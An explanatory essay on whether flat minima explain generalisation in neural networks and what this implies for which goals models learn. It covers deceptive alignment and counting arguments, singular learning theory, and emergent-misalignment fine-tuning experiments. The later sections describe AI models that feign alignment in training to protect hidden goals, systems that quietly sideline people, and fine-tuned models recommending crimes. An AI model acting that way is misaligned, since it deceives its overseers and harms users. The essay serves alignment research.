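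A simple model shows why no single measure could work for all data. In a diagonal linear network, each input has a coefficient βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, the product of two weights. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that, for suitably scaled shifts and uncorrelated inputs, average-case sharpness is the sum of the |βᵢ|, while worst-case sharpness is the largest |βᵢ|. A solution with coefficients (3, 0, 0) is therefore flatter on average than one with (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) (3 against 4.5), but sharper in the worst case (3 against 1.5). The first solution is the better guess if only a few inputs matter, and the second if they all do. When the researchers trained 200 such networks on a task with few relevant inputs, even average-case sharpness, the appropriate measure for that task, had a correlation of only about 0.8 with generalisation.

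Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, identify three scenarios for two-layer ReLU networks. In the first, they prove that the flattest solutions generalise. In the second, some of the flattest solutions do not generalise, and algorithms that minimise sharpness find solutions that generalise poorly. In the third, some of the flattest solutions also do not generalise, but the algorithms still find ones that do, so something other than flatness must help explain why.

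### Sharper networks that do better

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, controlled the comparison more closely. They trained ResNet-18, VGG-19 and a vision transformer under six conditions: a baseline, data augmentation (random crops and reflections), and weight decay, each with and without SAM. For each of ten random seeds, each network's six runs started from the same weights and used the data in the same order.

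They measured sharpness in three ways, and higher values mean sharper for all of them:

- SAM-sharpness is the average change in loss over 100 small shifts of the weights. It depends on the scale of the weights.
- The Fisher–Rao norm combines each weight with its gradient. Multiplying a layer by α divides its gradients by α, so the products do not change.
- Relative Flatness, despite its name, is a measure of sharpness. It combines the curvature of the loss in the final layer with the size of that layer's weights, and layer-wise rescaling does not affect it.

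Besides test accuracy, they measured calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. They also tested accuracy on images altered by noise, compression and contrast changes. The table gives averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The training accuracies are calculated from the test accuracies and the reported gaps between the two.

| Condition | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on corrupted images | SAM-sharpness | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative Flatness |
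|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 72.0% | 0.186 | 58.6% | 0.000014 | 0.032 | 35 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 0.108 | 66.3% | 0.000058 | 0.107 | 75 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 0.174 | 58.6% | 0.000034 | 0.065 | 60 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 100% | 80.2% | 0.096 | 67.1% | 0.000087 | 0.127 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 0.077 | 68.8% | 0.19 | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 0.014 | 71.4% | 0.13 | 5.57 | 4,971 |

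The baseline was the flattest network on all three measures, but it had the worst calibration and nearly the worst accuracy. The best network, trained with augmentation and SAM, had a Relative Flatness more than 140 times the baseline's (higher values mean a sharper network). Networks that differed only in their random seed agreed with each other more often when they were trained with SAM or augmentation. Mason-Williams and colleagues report the same pattern for VGG-19, for the vision transformer and on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100.

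There were exceptions. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAM alone raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% while slightly lowering its Fisher–Rao norm. Augmentation raised that norm more than fiftyfold but improved accuracy by only half a percentage point. For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.01, weight decay raised the norm from 0.004 to 5.1 and lowered accuracy from 86.5% to 83.6%. Sharper networks can therefore be more or less accurate than the baseline.

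Mason-Williams and colleagues interpret sharpness as a sign of how complex the learned function is. In a supporting experiment, they trained small networks to separate two rings of points. As the rings moved closer together, the trained networks became sharper on both invariant measures. Every network still classified the test points perfectly, so sharpness is not always a sign of memorisation.

A simpler possible explanation is that the sharper networks fitted their training data less closely. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained every image classifier for 100 epochs, whereas Jiang and colleagues stopped training when networks reached the same training loss. Under cross-entropy, gradients and curvature shrink towards zero as the loss does, so a network that has fitted its data very confidently will look flat. The baseline had reached 100% training accuracy and a loss of about 0.0001, while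 the augmented networks were still making training errors. Measuring the augmented networks on unaltered images left their Fisher–Rao norm and Relative Flatness about the same, so the choice of images at measurement does not explain the difference.

Results from varying SAM's radius ρ fit this explanation. At ρ = 0.25, test accuracy was 83.5% and the Fisher–Rao norm was 8.7. At ρ = 0.5, the norm rose to 14.8, but training accuracy was only about 64% and test accuracy 62.9%. At the smallest radius, 0.0025, the network was flatter and slightly more accurate than the baseline. Differences in confidence could also explain part of the link between sharpness and calibration, because an overconfident network has low curvature on its training data and high calibration error on test data.

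The two invariant measures can also rank networks differently, even though both remove the effect of rescaling. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, from which it could learn nothing useful, and measured its sharpness on the original labels. Its Relative Flatness was 47, far below the 2,903 of the augmented network that classified 88.6% of test images correctly, but its Fisher–Rao norm was 283, far above the augmented network's 3.94. Part of the reason for the disagreement is that the random-label network is not at a minimum of the loss on the original labels.

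These results are strong evidence against using sharpness as a general indicator of quality, but weaker evidence that good networks need to be sharp. The baselines were also poorly tuned. Geiping and colleagues reached 90.07% accuracy with the same type of network on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, compared with 72.0% here.

### How a correlation reverses across training recipes

Mason-Williams and colleagues repeated the ResNet-18 experiment with two batch sizes and two learning rates. Their averages show that the link between flatness and accuracy can depend on which networks a study includes.

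| Batch size | Learning rate | Relative Flatness, baseline | Test accuracy, baseline | Relative Flatness, augmentation and SAM | Test accuracy, augmentation and SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.001 | 34.6 | 72.0% | 4,971 | 90.8% |
| 128 | 0.001 | 27.9 | 76.7% | 7,533 | 92.1% |
| 256 | 0.01 | 16.6 | 83.8% | 1,173 | 93.1% |
| 128 | 0.01 | 8.8 | 85.0% | 2,354 | 93.3% |

Among the four baseline networks, flatter networks are always more accurate, so Kendall's τ between sharpness and test error is 1. Among the four networks trained with augmentation and SAM, τ is 0.33. Pooling all eight gives −0.29, because every network in the second group is both sharper and more accurate than every network in the first. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

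This happens because the settings affect sharpness and accuracy in different combinations. Within the baseline group, raising the learning rate or reducing the batch size lowered sharpness and raised accuracy. Adding augmentation and SAM raised both sharpness and accuracy, and increased Relative Flatness 70- to 270-fold, far more than the differences within either group. A study that varies only batch size and learning rate will therefore find that flatness predicts generalisation, while one that mainly compares regularised with unregularised networks may find the reverse.

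Keskar and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Networks with flatter minima were more accurate when batch size varied, but data augmentation made a large-batch network accurate even though its minimum stayed sharp.

### What the correlations leave open

A positive correlation within one training recipe does not show that flatness improves accuracy. Jiang and colleagues note that a larger learning rate might lower sharpness, which might then reduce the generalisation gap, or it might affect both separately, in which case flatness would contribute nothing. Comparing networks that differ in only one setting does not distinguish these possibilities, because that setting can still be the common cause.

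Matching seeds across runs also doesn't show whether sharpness affects generalisation. With matched seeds, researchers can attribute a change in accuracy to augmentation, for example, but augmentation changes sharpness, training loss and the learned function together. Mason-Williams and colleagues leave the causal relationship open.

A direct test would change sharpness and hold everything else fixed. Rescaling the layers easily changes the ordinary trace, but it leaves the function, and therefore the test error, the same. Rescaling doesn't change an invariant measure, so the experimenter has to change the solution in some other way, which may affect test error for reasons unrelated to flatness. Penalising sharpness during training has a further drawback, according to Jiang and colleagues. Ordinary training already has an implicit bias that the experimenter can't switch off, so a penalty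 that makes no difference might only be duplicating that bias.

Even if flatness reliably predicted test accuracy on data similar to the training set, that would be little evidence about whether it predicts safe behaviour in new situations. Tests on corrupted images and sketches use data that differ more from the training set, but the task remains the same and each image still has one correct label. None of these tests measures which goal a system pursues when its training data are compatible with several.

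The BERT experiment comes closest to this problem. Andriushchenko and colleagues drew their 50 models from a set of 100 that had nearly the same accuracy on MNLI. The shifted data came from HANS, a collection of sentence pairs designed to expose models that rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that two sentences with the same words mean the same thing. On one part of HANS, accuracy across the 100 models ranged from 5% to 55%. Neither tests on familiar data nor measurements of sharpness could reveal which models had learned the shortcut.

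## Arguments: what flatness would mean for the goals a model learns

Alignment researchers worry that models that perform equally well in training could have different goals, just as the BERT models learned different rules. Most arguments about which goals training favours appeal to simplicity, to how easily training can find a solution, or to how much of parameter space a solution occupies, and do not mention flatness. A theory of flat minima is relevant to goals only if it connects flatness to one of these properties.

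### Deceptive alignment

In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger calls a model deceptively aligned if it looks aligned in training because it is trying to look aligned, for the sake of some other goal. This is narrower than dishonesty, since a language model that could write correct code may still reproduce a common programming bug without any further purpose. A deceptively aligned model performs well to get through training with its own goal unchanged, and acts on that goal once it has a good opportunity.

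In training, such a model behaves exactly like one that really wants what its developers want, so the two have the same training loss. Hubinger compares three kinds of model that could reach perfect training performance, using an analogy from Buck Shlegeris about people who follow the Bible:

- An internally aligned model has the developers' objective as its own goal, as Jesus shares the values of God.
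- A corrigibly aligned model wants to find out what the developers want and do it, as Martin Luther studied the Bible in order to obey it. It contains a pointer to the objective instead of a full description.
- A deceptively aligned model has some unrelated long-term goal and obeys for its own benefit, as Blaise Pascal recommended believing in God to avoid hell.

Hubinger assumes that training is varied enough to make all three models understand the objective fully, so they differ only in their motives. He also assumes that the deceptive model has long-term goals. A model whose goals concerned only its current task would gain nothing from good behaviour whose benefits come later.

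Two models can have the same training-loss geometry and still behave differently after release. Let f = ax₁ + c·ReLU(x₂ − 1), where x₂ is 0 in every training example and 2 after release. The second term is zero throughout training, so neither the loss nor its Hessian depends on c. After release, the model still outputs ax₁ if c = 0, but it outputs ax₁ − 10 if c = −10. Gradient descent never changes c, so its starting value determines how much the output shifts after release.

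This toy model is an unrealistic picture of deception, because c has no role in how the model achieves low loss. A deceptive model would plan its good behaviour in training with the same machinery it later used against its developers, so its motives might affect the curvature. But the toy model shows that we cannot assume they would.

### Which motive is easiest to reach

Hubinger thinks researchers understand inductive biases too poorly to rely on one account of them, so he makes his case under two. Under high path dependence, similar training runs can end in very different models. His evidence includes BERT models that generalised differently after fine-tuning on the same data. Under low path dependence, similar runs converge on essentially the same simple solution. For this he cites grokking, in which a network memorises the training examples for an arithmetic task and much later learns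 the exact rule. He leans slightly towards low path dependence.

Theories of flatness differ in how much the end point of training depends on the starting point. In the model abx, implicit gradient regularisation shifts the end point only slightly, so the result still depends on the starting point. Label noise eventually leads to one of the flattest minima from almost any starting point.

The argument for high path dependence concerns the order in which a model learns things. Early in training, it acquires proxies, which are rough goals that correlate with the objective. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand edge learned to go right. Improving a proxy has diminishing returns, because once it gives the correct action in 99% of cases, only the remaining 1% provide pressure to correct it. Meanwhile, the model keeps learning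 about the world, including how its own training works, and at some point it represents the objective more accurately than its proxies do.

Training can then improve performance by connecting this understanding to the model's actions. It could replace the proxy with a pointer to the objective, but Hubinger expects that the pointer would need many small corrections before it identified the objective exactly. He argues that it is easier to turn the proxy into a long-term goal. A model that understands training and has the goal of collecting coins indefinitely has a reason, for now, to do whatever training rewards. It immediately performs as well as its knowledge allows, so changing its goal further would not improve its performance.

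This argument is about how fast the loss falls along different paths, which resembles the steepness that the modified loss penalises. If becoming deceptive improved performance abruptly, the path would be steep, and implicit gradient regularisation would slightly discourage it. However, the penalty is only a small correction to gradient flow, which follows the steepest way down. We can't infer from either whether changing a short-term goal into a long-term one is a steep direction in weight space, or even a single direction.

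Hubinger made a partial exception for language models that have only learned to predict text. Prediction is a simple objective, so a model might learn it fully before deception offers any advantage. He guessed, without much confidence, that pretraining would not produce deceptive models, but thought that fine-tuning for human approval could.

### Counting goals

For the case of low path dependence, Hubinger asks which kind of model is simplest. He divides a model into a world model, a procedure for finding good plans and a goal. All three kinds need the first two parts, so he compares only the goals. The internally aligned model has to specify the developers' whole objective, and the corrigibly aligned model needs an accurate pointer to it. The deceptive model can have any long-term goal, so it can have a very simple one. There are also far more long-term goals than goals that match the objective,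 which is the counting argument for deception.

For example, suppose the developers' objective takes 500 bits to specify and the simplest long-term goal takes 50. If deception needs m bits of extra machinery, the deceptive model is simpler whenever m is below 450. Hubinger takes m to be close to zero, because a capable planner can work out that good behaviour serves its goal. He does not know how large the overall difference in complexity between the two models is. If the aligned model needed 10 more bits than the deceptive one, it would be about 1,000 times less likely, which he thinks developers might overcome, but a difference of 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training.

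He grants that a preference for fast computation would favour aligned models, because deception takes extra reasoning. But he expects developers to move away from it, and cites double descent as evidence. In double descent, test error peaks when a network is just large enough to fit its training data and falls again as the network grows. The smallest network that fits the data, a rough stand-in for the fastest one, therefore generalises worst.

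*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) replies to a version of the counting argument in Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs*. It constructs a parallel argument with a false conclusion. Four-digit addition has 100 million possible problems, and one experiment trained a network on only 992 of them. The number of functions that fit those 992 problems has about 430 million digits, and almost none of these functions gets even half of the other problems right. Counting functions would therefore lead us to expect the network to fail on new problems, but it generalises.

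Networks can represent functions that produce such failures. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for poor performance on held-out data. These networks had nearly perfect training accuracy but did no better than chance on new examples, and many were close in parameter space to the networks that ordinary training finds. Ordinary training avoids these bad solutions, so it does not choose at random among the functions that fit the training data.

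Defenders of the counting argument reply that it should not count all functions equally. In the discussion below the essay, one commenter argues that counting and simplicity amount to the same thing, because a simple specification leaves more of a model's description free to vary. Suppose 20 bits describe a model. A goal that fixes 5 of them leaves 32,768 possible settings of the rest, while a goal that fixes 15 leaves 32. The simple goal therefore counts as much as 1,024 complicated ones. This weighting also explains why networks can learn addition, since the general rule is far simpler than a typical function that fits the training data.

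The corrected argument withstands the comparison with addition, but it now depends little on the number of possible goals. It depends mainly on which goals take few bits to specify in a neural network's weights, and nobody knows how to calculate that. Belrose and Pope add that a network may have no separate component for a goal. They regard a goal as a way of summarising patterns of behaviour that the network has learned from its data. If they are right, we cannot hold the planning machinery fixed and compare a 50-bit goal with a 500-bit one.

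Another commenter cites a CoinRun experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which randomising the coin's position in only a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to make the agent pursue the coin. A vast number of odd rules would also have fitted those episodes, so the intended goal had an advantage. But the agent was too simple to deceive anyone. A model that understands its training can do well in it with almost any long-term goal, so moving the coin would not rule out the other goals. The experiment therefore provides good evidence against naive counting for simple agents, but only weak evidence about models capable of deception.

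### What the literature on inductive bias can express

Belrose and Pope also argue that the known biases of neural networks count against scheming, and put the probability that it arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. One of these biases favours low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little when their inputs change. A scheming model would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could now succeed. The weakness of this argument is that a change in the input can be small in one representation and large in another, so a bias against sudden changes in the first may permit them in the second. For example, adding "not" changes a sentence by only a few characters, but a language model can respond very differently to the new sentence.

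Quintin Pope was more cautious in an earlier roundup of 16 papers on inductive bias. He found it very hard to express a tendency towards values or deception in any of the mathematical formalisms. His main example was the neural tangent kernel, which gives a list of functions and how easily a network learns each one. We can rank those functions by frequency, but not by how much they would incline the network towards a value such as liking geese.

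The roundup includes Barrett and Dherin's paper on implicit gradient regularisation. Pope suggests that human brains share the bias toward flat regions, because neurons probably do not make updates of the ideal size either. But a shared bias would give people and AI systems similar values only if flatness also constrained what those values were. Pope sees connecting low-level properties to high-level behaviour as the main obstacle for the neural tangent kernel, and proposes studying the kernels of pretrained language models, whose features may already correspond to meaningful concepts.

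Another paper in the roundup explains why flat minima might generalise. If the minimum of the test loss is displaced by Δ from the training minimum, and both have Hessian H, then the test loss at the training minimum is about ½ΔᵀHΔ above its lowest value. For a shift of 0.1, this is 0.01 along a direction with curvature 2 and 0.5 along one with curvature 100. The explanation requires the loss after release to be a slightly displaced copy of the training loss, which is not the case in the toy model with the hidden term c·ReLU(x₂ − 1). There, the training loss is perfectly flat in c, but the error after release is 10 at c = −10, so behaviour after release can change a great deal along a direction that is flat in training.

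The word "simple" causes a similar problem. In *Inductive biases stick around*, Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2019) argued from double descent that larger models can be simpler than smaller ones, so a bias towards simplicity will not disappear with scale. He took this as support for the idea that training will produce mesa-optimisers, models that search for plans using a goal of their own, because such models are simple and compressed. John Maxwell commented on the post that "simple" can mean either smooth or short to describe. A tall square wave, for example, has a short description but is not smooth. He added that mesa-optimisers and the models that training finds could both be compressible without being the same models, just as cats and dogs are both mammals. He doubted that SGD favours short descriptions, especially if it actually favours flat minima.

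Hochreiter and Schmidhuber link flatness to description length, since weights at a flat minimum can be written with fewer digits. This description length depends on how precisely a given network's weights must be specified, whereas Hubinger's argument concerns the length of the goal that those weights encode. An argument from flatness through simplicity to deception therefore uses two different kinds of simplicity.

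### Basin volume

The argument from basin volume is that training starts from random weights, so it should be more likely to find solutions that occupy more of parameter space. This argument does not rely on descriptions. Hubinger cites supporting evidence from Mingard and colleagues, who found that gradient descent reaches a given function about as often as random sampling of initial weights does, once they discard samples that do not fit the data. If this holds generally, a network's architecture and initial weights account for most of its inductive bias, and the size of the training steps matters much less.

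*Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (Hebbar, 2022) tries to explain which solutions occupy more parameter space. With N parameters and k training examples, the manifold of minima usually has N − k dimensions, but it can have more if some of the equations that the examples impose overlap. To measure the overlap, Hebbar builds a matrix G from the gradients of the network's output on each example. If the loss is the sum of squared errors, the Hessian at a perfect fit is 2GGᵀ, so it has the same rank as G. A lower rank means more flat directions.

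Hebbar's main claim is that the rank falls when a network discards information. If two inputs produce the same activations in some layer, everything after that layer is the same for both, and so are the gradients for all the later weights. For example, take a network with two ReLU units and seven parameters,

f(x) = c₁ReLU(a₁x + b₁) + c₂ReLU(a₂x + b₂) + d

and train it to output 0 at x = −2, 0 at x = −1 and 1 at x = 1. Two of its solutions are:

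| Solution | Rank of G | Dimensions of the solution surface | Output at x = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x), with the second unit inactive | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| ReLU(x + 1.5) − ½ReLU(x + 3) + ½ | 3 | 4 | −0.25 |

In the solution ReLU(x), both units are inactive at −2 and at −1, so the network does not distinguish these inputs. The other solution distinguishes them internally, but the difference cancels in its output. The two solutions also give different outputs for a new input. Unlike with the flat and sharp minima of abx, the difference in geometry here comes with a difference in function.

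The experiments gave the idea little support. In networks with about 20 parameters, trained on four data points, Hebbar found that the dimension of the surface poorly predicted which solution training would reach. Networks with more spare parameters were less likely to reach a reduced-rank solution, although different runs generalised more consistently. One explanation, which a commenter suggested and Hebbar found plausible, is that surfaces of the highest dimension are so rare that the others together contain more volume.

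Counting dimensions also treats every curved direction alike. Lucius Bushnaq points out in a comment that once the weights have a limited range, it matters whether a curved direction is extremely steep or nearly as wide as that range. Another commenter warns that low rank may be little more than a restatement of information loss, rather than something information loss explains.

Even an exact measure of volume near a minimum may not predict how likely training is to find it. *kh's shortform* describes a surface with two craters whose deepest points have identical surroundings. If a long valley leads down into only one of them, that crater drains a much larger area. "Basin" can mean either the region of low loss around a minimum or the region from which training reaches it. The chance of finding a solution depends on the second, which sharpness does not describe.

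The argument also lacks a step from discarded information to goals. A preference for discarding information need not count against deception, even though a deceptive model would have to retain the information it needs to recognise an opportunity. The rank of G reflects only differences among training inputs, so if no training input contains a convincing sign of release, the ability to recognise one need not affect the rank. In a comment on Hebbar's post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah explained that people hoped to learn from basin flatness whether SGD tends to find deceptive policies. He considered the evidence that SGD prefers flat basins inconclusive.

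### What the Hessian misses

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces the count of flat directions with a more exact measure of volume. As ε falls to zero, the volume of the set of parameters with loss below ε shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, up to logarithmic factors, where λ is the local learning coefficient. The smaller λ is, the more slowly the volume shrinks.

For L = x², the loss is below ε when x lies between −√ε and √ε, so the width is 2ε^(1/2) and λ is ½. For L = x⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is ¼.

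| Loss | Second derivative at 0 | Width where L < 10⁻⁴ | Width where L < 10⁻⁸ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 1/2 |
| 100x² | 200 | 0.002 | 0.00002 | 1/2 |
| x⁴ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1/4 |
| x⁶ | 0 | 0.43 | 0.093 | 1/6 |

At x = 0, the second derivative is zero whether the loss is x⁴, x⁶ or does not depend on x at all. The Hessian is therefore the same in all three cases, though the volume of the low-loss region around the minimum differs greatly. This is a serious limitation of the Hessian as a measure of flatness, because neural networks have many such degenerate directions.

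The table also shows that λ is the same for x² and 100x², although the second is a hundred times as sharp. In the model abx, λ is ½ at every minimum with ab = 1, so the rescaling objection does not apply to it. But λ is also ½ at every solution of the regression model w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂, even though these solutions have different sharpness and compute different functions. Gradient descent's drift towards flatness leaves λ unchanged in both models. Evidence that an algorithm lowers the Hessian's trace or largest eigenvalue is therefore not evidence that it lowers the local learning coefficient.

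The coefficient matters most in Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to each region of parameter space instead of following one path through it. Given n data points, the negative logarithm of a region's weight is approximately

nℓ + λ log n

where ℓ is the lowest loss in the region. Regions gain weight by fitting the data well and by having a small λ. At an ordinary minimum, sharpness affects only smaller terms that this formula leaves out.

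### When the simpler solution is the dangerous one

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use this formula to work out how long a simple, misaligned solution can be favoured over a complex, aligned one with a lower loss. If the loss differs by δ and the coefficient by Δλ, Bayesian inference prefers the simple solution as long as

n/log n < Δλ/δ

For example, if Δλ = 10, the misaligned solution is preferable until n reaches about 9,100 when δ = 0.01, or about 117,000 when δ = 0.001. Rare exceptions to a rule contribute little to the average loss, so a model that ignores them can remain preferable until n is large.

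Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect human values to contain many such exceptions and fine distinctions. A shortcut that satisfies a long specification in most cases could then be simpler than following it fully, even if full compliance has the lowest possible loss. They also worry about patterns that occur throughout real data. For instance, a very capable system might learn that human decisions are comparatively poor and gradually sideline people without openly contradicting them.

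Deceptive alignment is a different case, because a deceptive model and an aligned one have the same training loss. With δ = 0, the formula favours the solution with the smaller coefficient by a factor of n^Δλ. If Δλ = 1, this factor is 1,000 after 1,000 data points and a million after a million. More data of the same kind would correct the shortcut, but here it would only strengthen the preference for whichever model is simpler. We can't tell from the formula which one that is, but if the machinery for deception adds more complexity than a simple goal removes, the preference makes training safer.

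Some evidence suggests that SGD behaves like this. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe work by Carroll and colleagues on transformers that learn regression problems from examples in their input. Training first approached a solution that generalises to new problems, then moved to one that had memorised the training problems. The first solution had a lower estimated coefficient, so the order fits the theory, but in this experiment the simpler solution was the one that generalised.

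Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that SGD does not necessarily find the parameters that are most probable under Bayesian inference. Even within Bayesian learning, the geometry around a single minimum may not explain why a solution is likely. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* discusses networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, with squared error. It argues that in the regime where grokking occurs, the Bayesian weight of the general solution does not depend on a basin around a minimum. A coefficient measured at one trained network could then miss most of what makes that solution likely.

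To learn about goals from any of these quantities, researchers would have to compare solutions that fit the same training data but pursue different goals, and find that the geometry consistently favours one of them. The arguments about deceptive alignment rely on an assumed result of that comparison. Emergent misalignment is easier to test, because the same narrow training data can lead to either narrow or broad misbehaviour.

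## Language-model experiments: is broad misbehaviour the flatter solution?

Fine-tuning a language model means training it further on a smaller dataset. If every example in that dataset gives bad medical advice, the model could fit the examples by learning either a narrow rule (give bad medical advice) or a broad one (be harmful). Models often learn the broad rule, a result called emergent misalignment. Researchers have trained models to follow each rule and compared the loss around each model's weights.

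### From insecure code to broad misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of ordinary programming requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the flaws. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about unrelated subjects. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that they found misalignment in 20% of answers to eight questions they had selected and 6% of answers to 48 questions they had registered in advance.

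The insecure code alone does not explain the effect. In the controls summarised in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), models did not become broadly misaligned when trained on secure code or on educational insecure code, which users had requested for teaching. The result for educational code does not always replicate. When Nadaf fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned after training on the original insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

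These rates come from a second language model, which scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. According to work described in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the rates depend heavily on the choice of judge and threshold, so rates from different studies are not directly comparable.

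The training data matter too. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 were misaligned on the same test, though many of the test's questions are about safety and harm, which overlap with the training data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reported misalignment rates of 27% to 35% in models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

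### Training a model to misbehave in one domain only

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) treat the effect as a case study in inductive bias. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The fine-tuned model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

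The first attempt to keep the misbehaviour narrow added good advice on other subjects to the training data. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. Cutting that share to a twelfth removed the broad misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

What worked was a penalty on changes in behaviour outside medicine. They wrote parallel questions and answers for other domains and trained the model to minimise

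loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence on the other domains

The KL divergence measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of the original model. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. Some models trained with a smaller λ also scored 0% on the general questions, but became broadly misaligned when Soligo and colleagues scaled up the learned change in the weights. They therefore used only narrow models that passed this scaling test.

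Data mixing does not always fail. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned a smaller, 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a different set of bad medical advice. Each row of the table is a single run.

| Training | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | 19.8% | 51.7% |
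| With a KL penalty on the medical examples themselves | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| With 5% random harmless examples | 4.4% | 52.0% |
| With 5% selected harmless examples | 1.5% | 52.4% |

The examples in the last row were selected because misaligned models predict them much worse than aligned models do, so a small number was enough to make the narrow rule the better fit. This result is consistent with a preference for the broad rule, because the added examples change the training loss. But it suggests that the preference is easy to overcome when the data distinguish between the two rules.

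### Efficiency and stability

Soligo and colleagues compared narrow and general solutions for three kinds of trainable change, all at the middle layer of the network. The simplest was a steering vector, a list of 5,120 numbers that the model adds to its activations. The other two were low-rank adapters (LoRA), one of rank 1 and one of rank 32. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices A and B, so that the layer uses W₀ + AB. The rank is the width of the thin matrices.

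They call a solution efficient if it reaches a low loss with a small change to the model. To measure this, they multiplied the learned change Δ by a range of factors s and recorded the loss on the medical training data at each norm ‖sΔ‖. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm than the general ones to reach their lowest loss. Even at its best norm, each narrow solution had a higher loss than the corresponding general one.

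To measure stability, they replaced each trained vector or matrix x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²)x + εy

where y is random noise perpendicular to x. As ε grows, x′ turns away from the trained solution. The loss on the medical data rose faster for the narrow solution with all three kinds of change, and at every noise level they tried.

They also took models that had already learned the narrow solution, removed the KL penalty, and continued training on the medical data. Both the steering vector and the adapters moved to the general solution, and the models became broadly misaligned.

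In a third comparison, at equal norm, the general solution changed the model's predictions on text like its pretraining data more than the narrow solution did. Soligo and colleagues also found that models trained on different harmful datasets converge on the same direction in activation space. Adding this direction to an ordinary model makes it misaligned, and removing it from a misaligned model largely restores good behaviour.

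In slides for a talk on the work, Soligo and colleagues say that these metrics lack a strong theoretical grounding and that they did not test whether the metrics predict how a new model will generalise. They also describe emergent misalignment as obvious and non-deceptive, so it is not an example of deceptive alignment.

### How the stability test relates to sharpness

The noise test is closest to the Hessian trace. Suppose x has d entries and length R, and y has the same length as x, so that the formula preserves length. At a minimum, for small ε, the average rise in loss is about

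(ε²/2) · R² · tr(H)/d

where H is the Hessian with respect to x. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) derives a similar result for random changes to a model's weights, in which the expected damage is proportional to the average curvature. Noise tests are common for large models because the trace itself is expensive to estimate, the reason *TuneAhead* (2026) gives for using one. As with other random perturbations, the result gives little information about the largest eigenvalue.

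One advantage of the factor R² is that doubling A and halving B does not affect the result, because the noise scales with each matrix. The same rescaling can change the Hessian trace.

But the rise in loss scales with R², so a solution can fail the test just because its norm is larger. If the narrow solution has 1.5 times the norm of the general one and the same trace, its loss rises 2.25 times as much. The narrow solutions did tend to need larger norms, so their lower stability does not by itself show that they are sharper.

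A model with two parameters, g and n, illustrates the problem. The parameter g affects every answer and n affects only medical answers, so medical answers have a harmfulness of 2g + n and other answers have a harmfulness of 2g. The model is trained to give medical answers with a harmfulness of 2, and the loss is (2g + n − 2)²/2.

| Solution | g | n | Harmfulness outside medicine | Norm | Largest eigenvalue | Loss after noise with ε = 0.1 |
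|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0.080 |
| Broad | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.005 |
| Gradient descent from zero | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.89 | 5 | 0.00005 |

All three solutions have the same Hessian, so they are equally flat by trace or largest eigenvalue. But the broad solution has half the norm of the narrow one, and noise raises its loss only a sixteenth as much. Gradient descent starting from zero also reaches a solution that is mostly broad misbehaviour, at any learning rate small enough to converge, because the gradient always points along (2, 1). Training can therefore favour an efficient and stable broad solution without any bias toward flat minima.

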